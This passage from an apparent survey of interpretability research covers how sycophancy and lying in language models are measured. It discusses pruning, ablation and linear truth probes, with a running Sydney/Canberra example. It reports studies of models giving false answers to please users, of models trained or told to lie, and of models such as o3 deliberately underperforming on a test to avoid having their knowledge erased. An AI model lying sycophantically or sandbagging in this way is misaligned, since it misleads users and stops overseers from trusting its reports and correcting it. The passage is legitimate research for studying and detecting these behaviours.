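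These rates include corrections as well as errors, because on half of the questions the model began with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct. Even if every suggestion Opus 5 accepted from a credible source was correct, it rejected nearly half of the correct ones. Sonnet 5 must have accepted almost all of the false suggestions from credible sources and more than half of those from users. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, partly because it seldom changes its answer.

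This correlation could arise without any shared mechanism if some models are less likely to change their first answers. The researchers therefore looked for weights that support sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested what else depended on those weights.

1. They collected 512 examples in which the model gave way to a user, either by adopting a wrong answer or by dropping a correct one that the user had doubted.
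2. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much less likely those replies would become if the weight were zero. The estimate is −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*, averaged over the examples, where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability.
3. They made a similar estimate for ordinary factual questions and instructions, and protected the weights that mattered most there.
4. They set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, out of billions.

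Llama's flip rate fell from 57.4% to 37.5% on the kinds of prompt used to choose the weights. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location left it at 57.4%. Both models' scores on general tests stayed close to their original level.

All the claims in the 512 examples came from the user, but the pruned models also responded less to reliable sources, including when the source was right. The table gives the log-odds shift in the direction each claim supported.

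| Claim | Llama, before and after pruning | Qwen, before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| A user asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| A reliable source asserts the correct answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| A user doubts a correct answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 14.05 → 8.53 |
| A reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 → 1.57 | 17.20 → 11.29 |

In Llama, an intervention aimed at sycophancy weakened a useful behaviour more than the sycophancy itself. It reduced the effect of a reliable source's correction by 53% and the effect of a user's false assertion by 35%. In Qwen, it reduced the effect of the correction by 25% and that of the false assertion by 42%.

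The researchers then chose a new set of 1,000 weights, using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. Of these weights, 38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. For comparison, choosing the sycophancy weights again from new examples reproduced 84.7% and 69.9% of them. Weights chosen for recalling facts overlapped with the sycophancy set by only about 1%.

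So the two behaviours rely on some of the same weights, though what those weights do may be simpler than "updating" suggests. Many of the examples in both sets name an option that the model then gives as its answer, and the shared weights might just help the model copy it. The recall test can't rule this out, because its prompts contained no claim to copy. Copying fits Llama's results fairly well, since pruning weakened the effect of assertions much more than that of doubts, which offer no alternative answer. In Qwen, pruning weakened both effects about equally, so copying can't be the whole explanation there.

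Training produces a similar trade-off. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four open models by having a user either name a wrong answer and ask "Are you sure?" or supply a reference note that supported the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers when challenged and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given the note. All four models were less persuaded by the same note when the user presented it as their own opinion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that users have special authority.

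Ma and colleagues then trained the models to stand firm. On one fact-checking dataset, Llama's rate of giving way fell by 32.9 points, but its rate of accepting good evidence fell by about 50 points. Training the models both to stand firm and to accept good evidence avoided this trade-off on three of four datasets for Llama, but on only one of four for Qwen3 8B. A developer who reports only that a model gives way less often may have made it more stubborn, which would help in the Sydney conversation but do harm when the user is right.

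### When no single sentence is responsible

Deleting one sentence works best when one sentence caused the answer, but in a long conversation the influence may be spread over many turns. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer risky requests. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political issues after reading books and other long texts by political and historical figures.

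Nobody was trying to persuade Grok 4. In another condition, where the models researched the topics on the web and kept shorter notes, GPT-5's stated positions changed by only 1.7%, so random variation between answers seems to explain little of the change on the political questions, at least for GPT-5.

The researchers also masked the sentences in each text that were closest in meaning to the survey question, but this did not reliably remove the shift. With the conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position 90% of the time after reading the full text and 83.3% of the time with the 50 most relevant sentences masked. Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information in it.

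Their results for Grok 4 also allow another reading. When it read only the 50 most relevant sentences from those texts, it changed its position 90% of the time, as often as after the full text. Either part was apparently enough alone, so removing one changed little. An ablation can make a cause look unimportant because another cause is still there. If the user in the Sydney conversation had said that they lived in Australia, that their teacher had taught them this and that a map agreed, the model might still answer Sydney after any one of these remarks was deleted. The investigator would have to delete them in combination, or start with none and add them back one at a time.

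These experiments measured what the models said and which actions they chose, and Geng and colleagues warn that neither may match an internal belief. The topics were also matters of opinion. A model that changes its stated view on gun control after reading a book may be much less likely to change its answer to a factual question, such as what the capital of Australia is.

### Contradictions without any pressure

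A model can also contradict itself when the conversation contains no pressure that could be removed. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models puzzles about invented people, with a shuffled list of who can contact whom. Contact passes along a chain, so if Ann can contact Bob and Bob can contact Cara, Ann can contact Cara. In the main puzzles, one link is missing, so the person at the start can't contact the person at the end.

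After the model answered, the researchers asked an easier question about a shorter part of the same chain that included the same gap, and they treated the answer as the model's belief. If the model answers yes to the long question and no to the short one, its answers contradict each other, even though nobody wanted a particular answer.

Such contradictions became more common as the chains grew, though some weaker models guessed on the longest ones. With ten people in the chain, GPT-4o contradicted itself this way 44.9% of the time. When the researchers reversed the question, asking whether one person *cannot* contact the other, the rate was 17.4%. In a control that repeated the question, the rate was 0.5%, so asking twice explains little of the effect. OpenAI's o4-mini almost never contradicted itself at this length.

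Wu and colleagues then added pressure from a user, who said they had a strong intuition that a path existed and asked the model to confirm it. This made GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B more likely to say that people were connected, but it barely changed how often the models contradicted themselves, which depended mainly on the length of the puzzle.

The researchers call this deception, partly because each model's errors consistently went one way, toward either inventing links or overlooking them. They concede that the contradictions alone can't distinguish a lie from a lack of ability. The consistent errors can't either, since a model that loses its place in a chain of 40 names may tend to guess the same way each time. One example looks more like a shortcut than a lie. Qwen3 235B wrote 3,130 characters of reasoning about a long puzzle and included a link that didn't exist, then wrote 19,033 characters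 about the easier follow-up and got it right.

This is a problem for any test that compares an easy neutral question with a harder one under pressure, as a careless version of MASK might. Suppose the assistant names Canberra as Australia's capital when asked directly, but schedules an embassy visit in Sydney while planning a tour of 12 countries for an insistent user. Either the user's insistence or the length of the task may have caused the mistake. To find out which, the investigator needs an equally long task without the insistence.

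### When the model gives a different reason

Asking the assistant why it said Sydney may not be enough, because a model's account of its reasons may not match what changes its behaviour. Ablation can reveal the mismatch.

Researchers asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the review with a harmless one, it never added one.

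When asked to justify its edits, Kimi cited protecting investors and complying with the law in nearly every case, and ethical concerns in 84%. Each reason was then removed in turn. The rate of warnings fell from 65% to 54% with a statement that investors faced no financial harm, and to 56% with an assurance that the operations were legal. Removing the ethical concerns by having the surveillance track vehicles instead of people had the largest effect, lowering the rate to 35%, although Kimi had cited those concerns least often.

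Kimi's account still had some value. When the researchers made Kimi rank its motives, it put human rights first, in line with the ablations. When they changed the recipient, Kimi warned the company's board 88% of the time and its landlord only 11%. Investors' interests may therefore matter more than the drop to 54% suggests. The statement that investors are safe may not have convinced Kimi, in which case the ablation did not remove concern for investors as a reason.

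Removing one factor at a time can also hide a cause. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate of warnings by only six percentage points. After the researchers had removed several stronger reasons, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

A dispute about another experiment shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of ablation. Some models deliberately give wrong answers on an arithmetic test after reading that developers will erase the models' knowledge of arithmetic if they score high. The models may be trying to prevent the erasure, or they may think that the user wants a low score. When researchers rewrote the instructions to remove that ambiguity, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 largely stopped making deliberate errors. The researchers took this as evidence that the models had been confused.

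A researcher who had worked on the earlier tests of o3 objected that some set of edits will remove almost any bad behaviour. He pointed to experiments that changed the consequence of a high score instead. Without the ambiguous sentence, o3 still underperformed under many wordings when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the consequence was unrelated to either. Confusion about the user's wishes doesn't predict that difference. The first team accepted that they had overstated their conclusion about o3 but stood by the one about R1.

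The same objection applies to the Sydney conversation. Deleting "I live there" might change the assistant's answer back to Canberra whether the remark had persuaded it or had only made it reluctant to disagree. Replacing the remark with "I've never been to Australia, but I'll be upset if you say it isn't Sydney" would be more informative. This weakens the evidence and increases the social pressure, so the assistant should become more likely to answer Canberra if it had been persuaded, and less likely if it had been reluctant to disagree.

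## Training a probe for truth and testing whether it transfers

Replacing "I live there" with a different remark can show what made the assistant change its answer from Canberra to Sydney, but not whether its representation of the capital changed too. A probe, which estimates from the activations whether a statement is true, can help settle that if it is trustworthy, but it is hard to find out whether it is.

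### Building a linear probe

1. Write statements that are clearly true or clearly false, in equal numbers.
2. Run each one through the model and save the activations from one layer at one position. Researchers often use the last token, because earlier ones can't reflect the whole statement.
3. Find a direction in the activations along which true and false statements separate, called a truth direction.
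4. Test it on statements that played no part in the training.

The simplest method for the third step is to subtract the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers at each position, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Training statement | True? | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | Yes | (5, 7) |
| Tokyo is the capital of Japan. | Yes | (3, 9) |
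| Lyon is the capital of France. | No | (3, 1) |
| Osaka is the capital of Japan. | No | (1, 3) |

The true statements average (4, 8) and the false ones (2, 2), so the truth direction is (2, 6). The average of all four is (3, 5). A new statement with activations (*a*, *b*) gets the score 2(*a* − 3) + 6(*b* − 5), and a positive score means "true". Suppose "Canberra is the capital of Australia" produces (4, 7) and the same sentence about Sydney produces (2, 4). Their scores are 2 + 12 = 14 and −2 − 6 = −8, so the probe classifies both correctly.

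Logistic regression, the usual alternative, converts the score *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−*s*), and adjusts the direction until the probabilities best fit the labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point out that this can tilt the probe away from the truth direction when another feature overlaps with it, a problem the difference of means avoids.

Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

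Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and tested it on the other 20%. A probe can pass that test by learning a quirk of the dataset, so they also tested the probes on other subjects. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another identified correct translations of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy in the two larger LLaMA 2 models. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text. These did worse than chance at identifying true statements in datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. So the truth probes were detecting more than plausible wording.

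In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest that a text predictor may develop a truth direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Telling them apart then helps to predict the text. A one-layer toy model trained on such data developed a truth direction.

### Finding the direction without labels

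Labels restrict training to questions people can already answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces labels with the rule that a statement and its denial can't both be true.

1. Answer each question both ways. "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" becomes one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No".
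2. Record the activations for both. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a probe to give each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", while keeping this loss as small as possible:

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises hedging, since without it a probe that gave 0.5 to every answer would have zero loss. Probabilities of 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.8 for "No" give a loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, whereas 0.5 for both gives a loss of 0.25. Swapping 0.1 and 0.8 leaves the loss at 0.02, so CCS divides the answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues used the more accurate of the two possible labellings, so accuracy could not fall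 below 50%.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also added questions with wrong answers to the context. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this if the context changed the model's answers but not its internal representation, though the result comes from a single model.

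CCS did much worse in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which tested it on simple statements and their negations in LLaMA 30B. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In most runs, the probe had learned to detect negations, despite the subtraction meant to prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that the most prominent difference left after the subtraction may not be knowledge.

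Levinstein and Herrmann also object that consistency alone can't pick out truth, even with better subtraction, because many other properties obey the rule as well as truth does. For example, the probability that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also add up to one.

### When "not" reverses the reading

Probes trained with labels were also less accurate on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a published probe, trained it on ordinary statements from several subjects and tested it on scientific facts. At the last layer, it was 82.6% accurate on the original facts but 40.8% accurate on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 52.6%.

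They argue that just adding more negations isn't enough, because a probe learns whatever property matches the labels. Over a limited set of statements, "accepted by scientists" or "easily verified online" may match the labels as well as truth does. For example, many people think Sydney is Australia's capital, so a probe that had learned "commonly believed" might score that claim as true even in a model that represents it as false.

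Even an accurate probe might not measure belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle who is always wrong about stock prices. Someone who reverses his predictions can forecast prices perfectly, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares based on his own predictions. Similarly, a probe might extract the truth from activations in a form the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore set a stricter standard for belief: a pattern in the activations must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be capable of being wrong.

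Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failure on negations. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace of the activations. One direction separates true from false whether or not the sentence contains "not". The other also separates them, but true and false swap sides when the sentence is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences picks up a mixture of the two directions.

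In the two-number example, the first number is higher for all true statements, while the second is higher for true affirmative statements and false negated ones. Suppose the training set also includes negated sentences, which average (4, 2) when true and (2, 8) when false. The combined averages are then (4, 5) for true statements and (2, 5) for false ones, so the truth direction changes from (2, 6) to (2, 0).

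| Test statement | True? | Activations | Affirmative training only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | Yes | (4, 7) | +14 | +2 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | No | (2, 4) | −8 | −2 |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia. | No | (2, 8) | +16 | −2 |
| Sydney is not the capital of Australia. | Yes | (4, 3) | −10 | +2 |

Bürger and colleagues used the general direction to detect simple lies with 95% accuracy and more realistic ones with 82%. This answers the objection about negation but not the one about belief. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger accepted that the general direction might be a combination of other features, in which case it could fail on some new kind of text.

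The two-dimensional picture also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative sentences almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way ranked negated sentences well. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions accounted for about equal shares of the difference between true and false, so Poulis and colleagues think the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing.

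They also found that adding "Is the following correct?" to the prompt changed the truth direction, and that probes trained without the question transferred poorly to prompts that included it. An investigator studying the Sydney conversation therefore can't assume that a probe trained on standalone sentences will work on an assistant's reply.

### Five kinds of truth and two unusual lies

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* asks how far one truth direction extends. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built datasets for five kinds of truth:

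- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical (humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes)
- logical (99 is less than 100)
- fictional (Peter Pan can fly)
- ethical (whether a described action is wrong)

The first four have about 1,200 statements each and the ethical set has 4,000.

They added two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a multiple-choice science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a short biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who endorsed a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. They paired each lie with a control in which the same expert endorsed the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish the lies from the controls by detecting agreement.

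In the other dataset, the user expects false statements instead of true ones. The user asks the model to "pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and a true or false statement follows. False statements fit this request, and the researchers labelled the true ones as lies.

For the main experiments, they used logistic regression on activations from layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over all the tokens of the reply. They divided each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes also transferred well among the five kinds of truth. For example, one trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. Transfer to older tests of lying, such as an insider trading scenario, was good in some cases and poor in others.

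On both new datasets, probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing. A probe that followed literal truth would score near 0 on the expectation-inverted set, because the researchers labelled the true statements as lies. The score near 0.55 on that set suggests that the instruction to be dishonest disrupted the probes' tracking of literal truth but did not make them track honesty instead.

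The probe's near-chance transfer to sycophancy could mean that it misses sycophantic lies or that there were few lies to detect, an ambiguity that matters for the Sydney case. If the model sincerely accepted the expert's answer, it would believe its reply in both the "lie" and the control, and a perfect belief probe would score about 0.5. The model changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident. Many of the changes therefore concerned questions on which an expert's opinion might reasonably persuade it. The researchers partly checked whether sincere persuasion explained the result by keeping only the questions the model had first answered with more than 50% confidence or, separately, only those it had answered correctly. Both versions gave similar results.

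A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including sycophancy, so the activations differ between an answer the model switched to and one it held from the start. This is evidence that the expert's claim did not erase every trace of the first answer. It is less clear whether the trace marks the new answer as false, because the probe might be detecting a conflict between the expert's claim and the model's earlier preference.

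Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions ranging from ones that work for every kind of statement to ones that work for only one kind. To separate them, they trained a probe on all the datasets together, removed its direction from the activations and trained another probe on what was left. The accuracy of the first direction alone ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that performed well on one dataset and near chance on most of the rest.

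But a direction that works on eight or so known datasets may fail on the next one. The researchers recommend training on data as varied as possible and assuming that the probe will still miss some kinds of lie. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports some improvement from training probes only on the few directions that best distinguish the personas a model can adopt. Those probes transferred better across deception and sycophancy datasets than probes trained on the full activations.

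### Predicting which probes will transfer

The ordinary way to compare two probes is to measure the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This gives every dimension equal weight. Yet in Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all the variation among statements lies along fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions, and differences along the others hardly affect a probe's scores. Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine:

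cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / (√(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A) √(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B))

Here *w*_A and *w*_B are the directions of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how much the activations vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem nearly opposed. But if the data have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, and the two vary independently, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, and the probes would rank most statements alike.

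Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred (*R*² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is less surprising given that the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test dataset. The probe trained on that dataset separates its two classes almost perfectly, so its scores are nearly equivalent to the labels. The measure can't be calculated without this second probe, so although it explains why a probe for ordinary truths misses sycophancy, an investigator can't use it to predict performance on a kind of lie for which nobody has labelled examples.

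### Base models, chat models and steering

Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models to find out whether post-training had separated sycophancy from other falsehoods. They trained probes on four kinds of truth, leaving out ethics, and tested the probes on sycophantic lies.

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

A third, smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. In two Qwen models, the drop appeared only when the researchers used a setting that keeps a probe's weights smaller, so the effect may depend partly on the probe's training. The researchers suggest that this change in geometry could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison shows a correlation and doesn't establish causation. Even a detector with a score of 0.74 would miss many sycophantic lies or raise many false alarms.

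Ying and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions, which is Levinstein and Herrmann's second condition. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 on 1,024 factual questions and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it further.

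These effects are too small to correct many answers. They were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, reaching about +0.10 and −0.11. The general direction may help detect falsehoods even if the model makes little use of it. Pandey switched off model components and found closer links between sycophancy and lying.

### Probes that follow something other than truth

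Sycophantic answers give the user what they asked for, and many probes seem to score obedient answers as true. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They asked Llama 3.3 70B sums such as 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets. They then compared probe scores for a correct reply in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and an incorrect reply in square brackets, "[11]". Nearly all of the eight earlier types of probe ranked wrong answers that followed the instruction above right answers that didn't.

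One further test made the false answer more probable than the true one, and another gave the model a character who privately believed the false answer. The researchers also had models play characters such as a flat-earther, and placed a true reply and a false reply after the same character description. The table gives the AUROC of four probes for ranking true replies above false ones.

| Training data | Same character | False answer more probable | Character believes falsehood | False answer obeys instruction |
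|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, in chat format | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe to avoid these confusions, so its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising. In its additional training examples, the obedient answer was always false, so the probe could not learn to detect obedience instead of truth. Its score on the characters is better evidence, because its training data included no characters. There are probably other confusions that nobody has tested. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but only 0.171 on the characters.

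A low probe score can also give the false impression that a model no longer represents the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained a version of Gemma 2 9B to report a secret bit, either 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt stated the bit, it may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt.

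Probes also do worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested two activation probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities, measuring balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest replies). The typical score was 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the original models to lie, and 0.50 to 0.65 on the versions trained to lie. Fine-tuning can also leave traces in the activations, which makes such models harder to interpret. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

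### What a silent probe can show

Suppose the assistant says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a probe trained on ordinary facts does not flag the answer as false. The model may have come to represent Sydney as the capital. But the probe could also have missed a lie because it does not transfer to sycophantic lies, because it learned to track obedience instead of truth, or because it reads the wrong layer.

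How much the absence of a flag should count depends on how often the probe flags known cases. Suppose it flags 15% of sycophantic lies and 10% of sincere errors, leaving 85% of the lies and 90% of the errors unflagged. If the probe doesn't flag an answer, an investigator who started out thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance of a sincere error at 90/(90 + 85), or 51%, barely above the 50% they started with. If the probe flagged 95% of the lies instead, the absence of a flag would raise the chance to about 95%.

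Before interpreting a probe's reading of the Sydney answer, an investigator should therefore check the following.

| Check | In the Australian example |
|---|---|
| It works on new subjects and on negated statements. | It scores "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" as false. |
| It does not follow probability or popular belief. | It scores common mistakes about other capitals as false. |
| It does not follow obedience. | When the user demands a wrong answer and the assistant says Canberra, it scores the answer as true. |
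| It separates true and false answers in the same context. | With "Canberra" and "Sydney" each inserted after the user's objection, it ranks Canberra higher in cases where the belief is known to have survived. |
| It flags known sycophantic lies. | It flags "Sydney" when the assistant still sends a foreign ambassador to Canberra. |
| It does not flag sincere changes of mind. | It accepts a new capital when a reliable source reports that a country has moved its government. |
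| Its result does not depend on one layer or wording. | Neighbouring layers and other phrasings of the question give similar scores. |
| It stays the same across the comparison. | The investigator uses one probe before and after the user's objection, without retraining it in between. |

The last check matters because retraining a probe can create a difference by itself. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B one set of instructions and read the same activations with two probes, one retrained for those instructions and one trained for an earlier set. Both probes scored perfectly on conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the earlier probe scored 0.986. Using one fixed probe throughout removes this source of variation, though its reading can still drift over a long conversation.

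The hardest of these requirements is having known sycophantic lies, because someone has to establish that the model disbelieved what it said. Cooney and colleagues point out that establishing this is already a form of lie detection. An investigator can test a probe only on lies that another method can catch, such as the question about the ambassador, and has to hope that the probe also works on lies that no other method can catch.

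## Following the representation of truth through a conversation

An investigator can apply one fixed probe before and after the user objects to see whether the objection changed how the assistant represents Australia's capital. Lampinen and colleagues used this method on Gemma 3 27B in longer and stranger conversations.

### Scoring both answers to a question

1. The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions, then filtered them by hand so that "yes" and "no" were right equally often. Generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, should have the same answer in any conversation. Topic questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (meaning subjective experiences), concerned whatever the conversation was about.
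2. They added each question to the end of the conversation so far, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer.
3. They trained a probe on 90% of the generic questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones.
4. They applied that probe to the remaining generic questions and to the topic questions at each stage of the conversation.

Because the researchers supplied the answers, they got a score even for an answer the model would never choose. They combined the scores into a margin:

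margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

Here φ(*q*, *a*⁺) is the probe's score for the factual answer to question *q*, and φ(*q*, *a*⁻) is its score for the other answer. The sum runs over all the questions. These invented scores show how the margin might change in the Sydney conversation.

| Question | When | Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Factual minus non-factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Canberra the capital? | Before the objection | +3 | −2 | 5 |
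| Is Sydney the capital? | Before the objection | −2 | +2 | 4 |
| Is Canberra the capital? | After the objection | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Is Sydney the capital? | After the objection | +1 | −2 | −3 |

The margin falls from 9 to −5, so the probe now ranks the answers in the wrong order. If the conversation had lowered every score by the same amount, the margin would have stayed at 9, which is useful because a long conversation can somewhat lower a probe's factuality scores for all answers. But the margin is a sum, so one large reversal can outweigh several answers whose scores barely changed.

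### Opposite day

A short script was enough to reverse the researchers' first probe in Gemma. In the script, a user says that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted replies include the claims that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. After this script, the probe scored false answers to other science questions as more factual than true ones. A similar probe for ethics also reversed, as did both kinds of probe in Qwen3 14B.

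A few lines of a children's game probably did not change what Gemma represents about the sun. More plausibly, the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give. In ordinary conversations that is also the true answer, an ambiguity Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing".

Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, labelled according to the real facts. A probe that fits both these and the ordinary examples has to use something that tracks the facts even when the expected answer changes. They used this second probe for the main experiments, although the first gave similar results there.

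### What two conversations changed

One test conversation, taken from earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which are energy centres in some Indian religious traditions, and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers replayed both as though it had produced the model's side.

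The probe's margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same through both conversations, while the margin for topic questions turned negative. Gemma's answers followed a similar pattern. The table gives the share of questions it answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
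| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The researchers count it as factual for the model to deny having qualia, so which answers about consciousness are correct is debatable. The chakra questions have clearer answers, and Gemma got all of them wrong after the conversation. The percentages are consistent with as few as 22 questions on consciousness and 18 on chakras, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the change.

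The general facts were also stable partly because the researchers chose the layer at which the probe best classified held-out generic questions, and they included the test conversations when choosing it. However, the results were fairly consistent across the later layers, so the reversal on topic questions does not depend on one favourable layer.

Replaying a script might itself change the representations, because it attributes to Gemma things it would not have said. To check, the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, changing the user's messages only where those replies required it. The representations changed in much the same way.

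Smaller models changed less. The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed a weaker form of the reversal, and the 4B version showed little change on the topic questions, perhaps because it makes less use of a long context. Qwen3 14B could not serve as a comparison on these conversations because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly before any conversation, too few for a reliable baseline.

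### Arguments, stories and self-criticism

In another script, two copies of a language model debate whether they are conscious. The factuality margin swung back and forth as Gemma switched between the roles.

Stories changed the representations much less than the conversations did. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly moved the representations of related claims. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, with the same name as the model under test, moved them somewhat more. In both cases the user had asked for a story, so the context made clear that the text was fiction.

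The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. The user says that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its replies, and the model's scripted answer criticises what it said earlier. This moved the margin for topic questions much of the way back toward the factual side, but did not make it positive. It also lowered the margin for generic questions, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of those correctly, so the probe's reading can apparently change without a matching change in the answers.

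### Instructions to deceive

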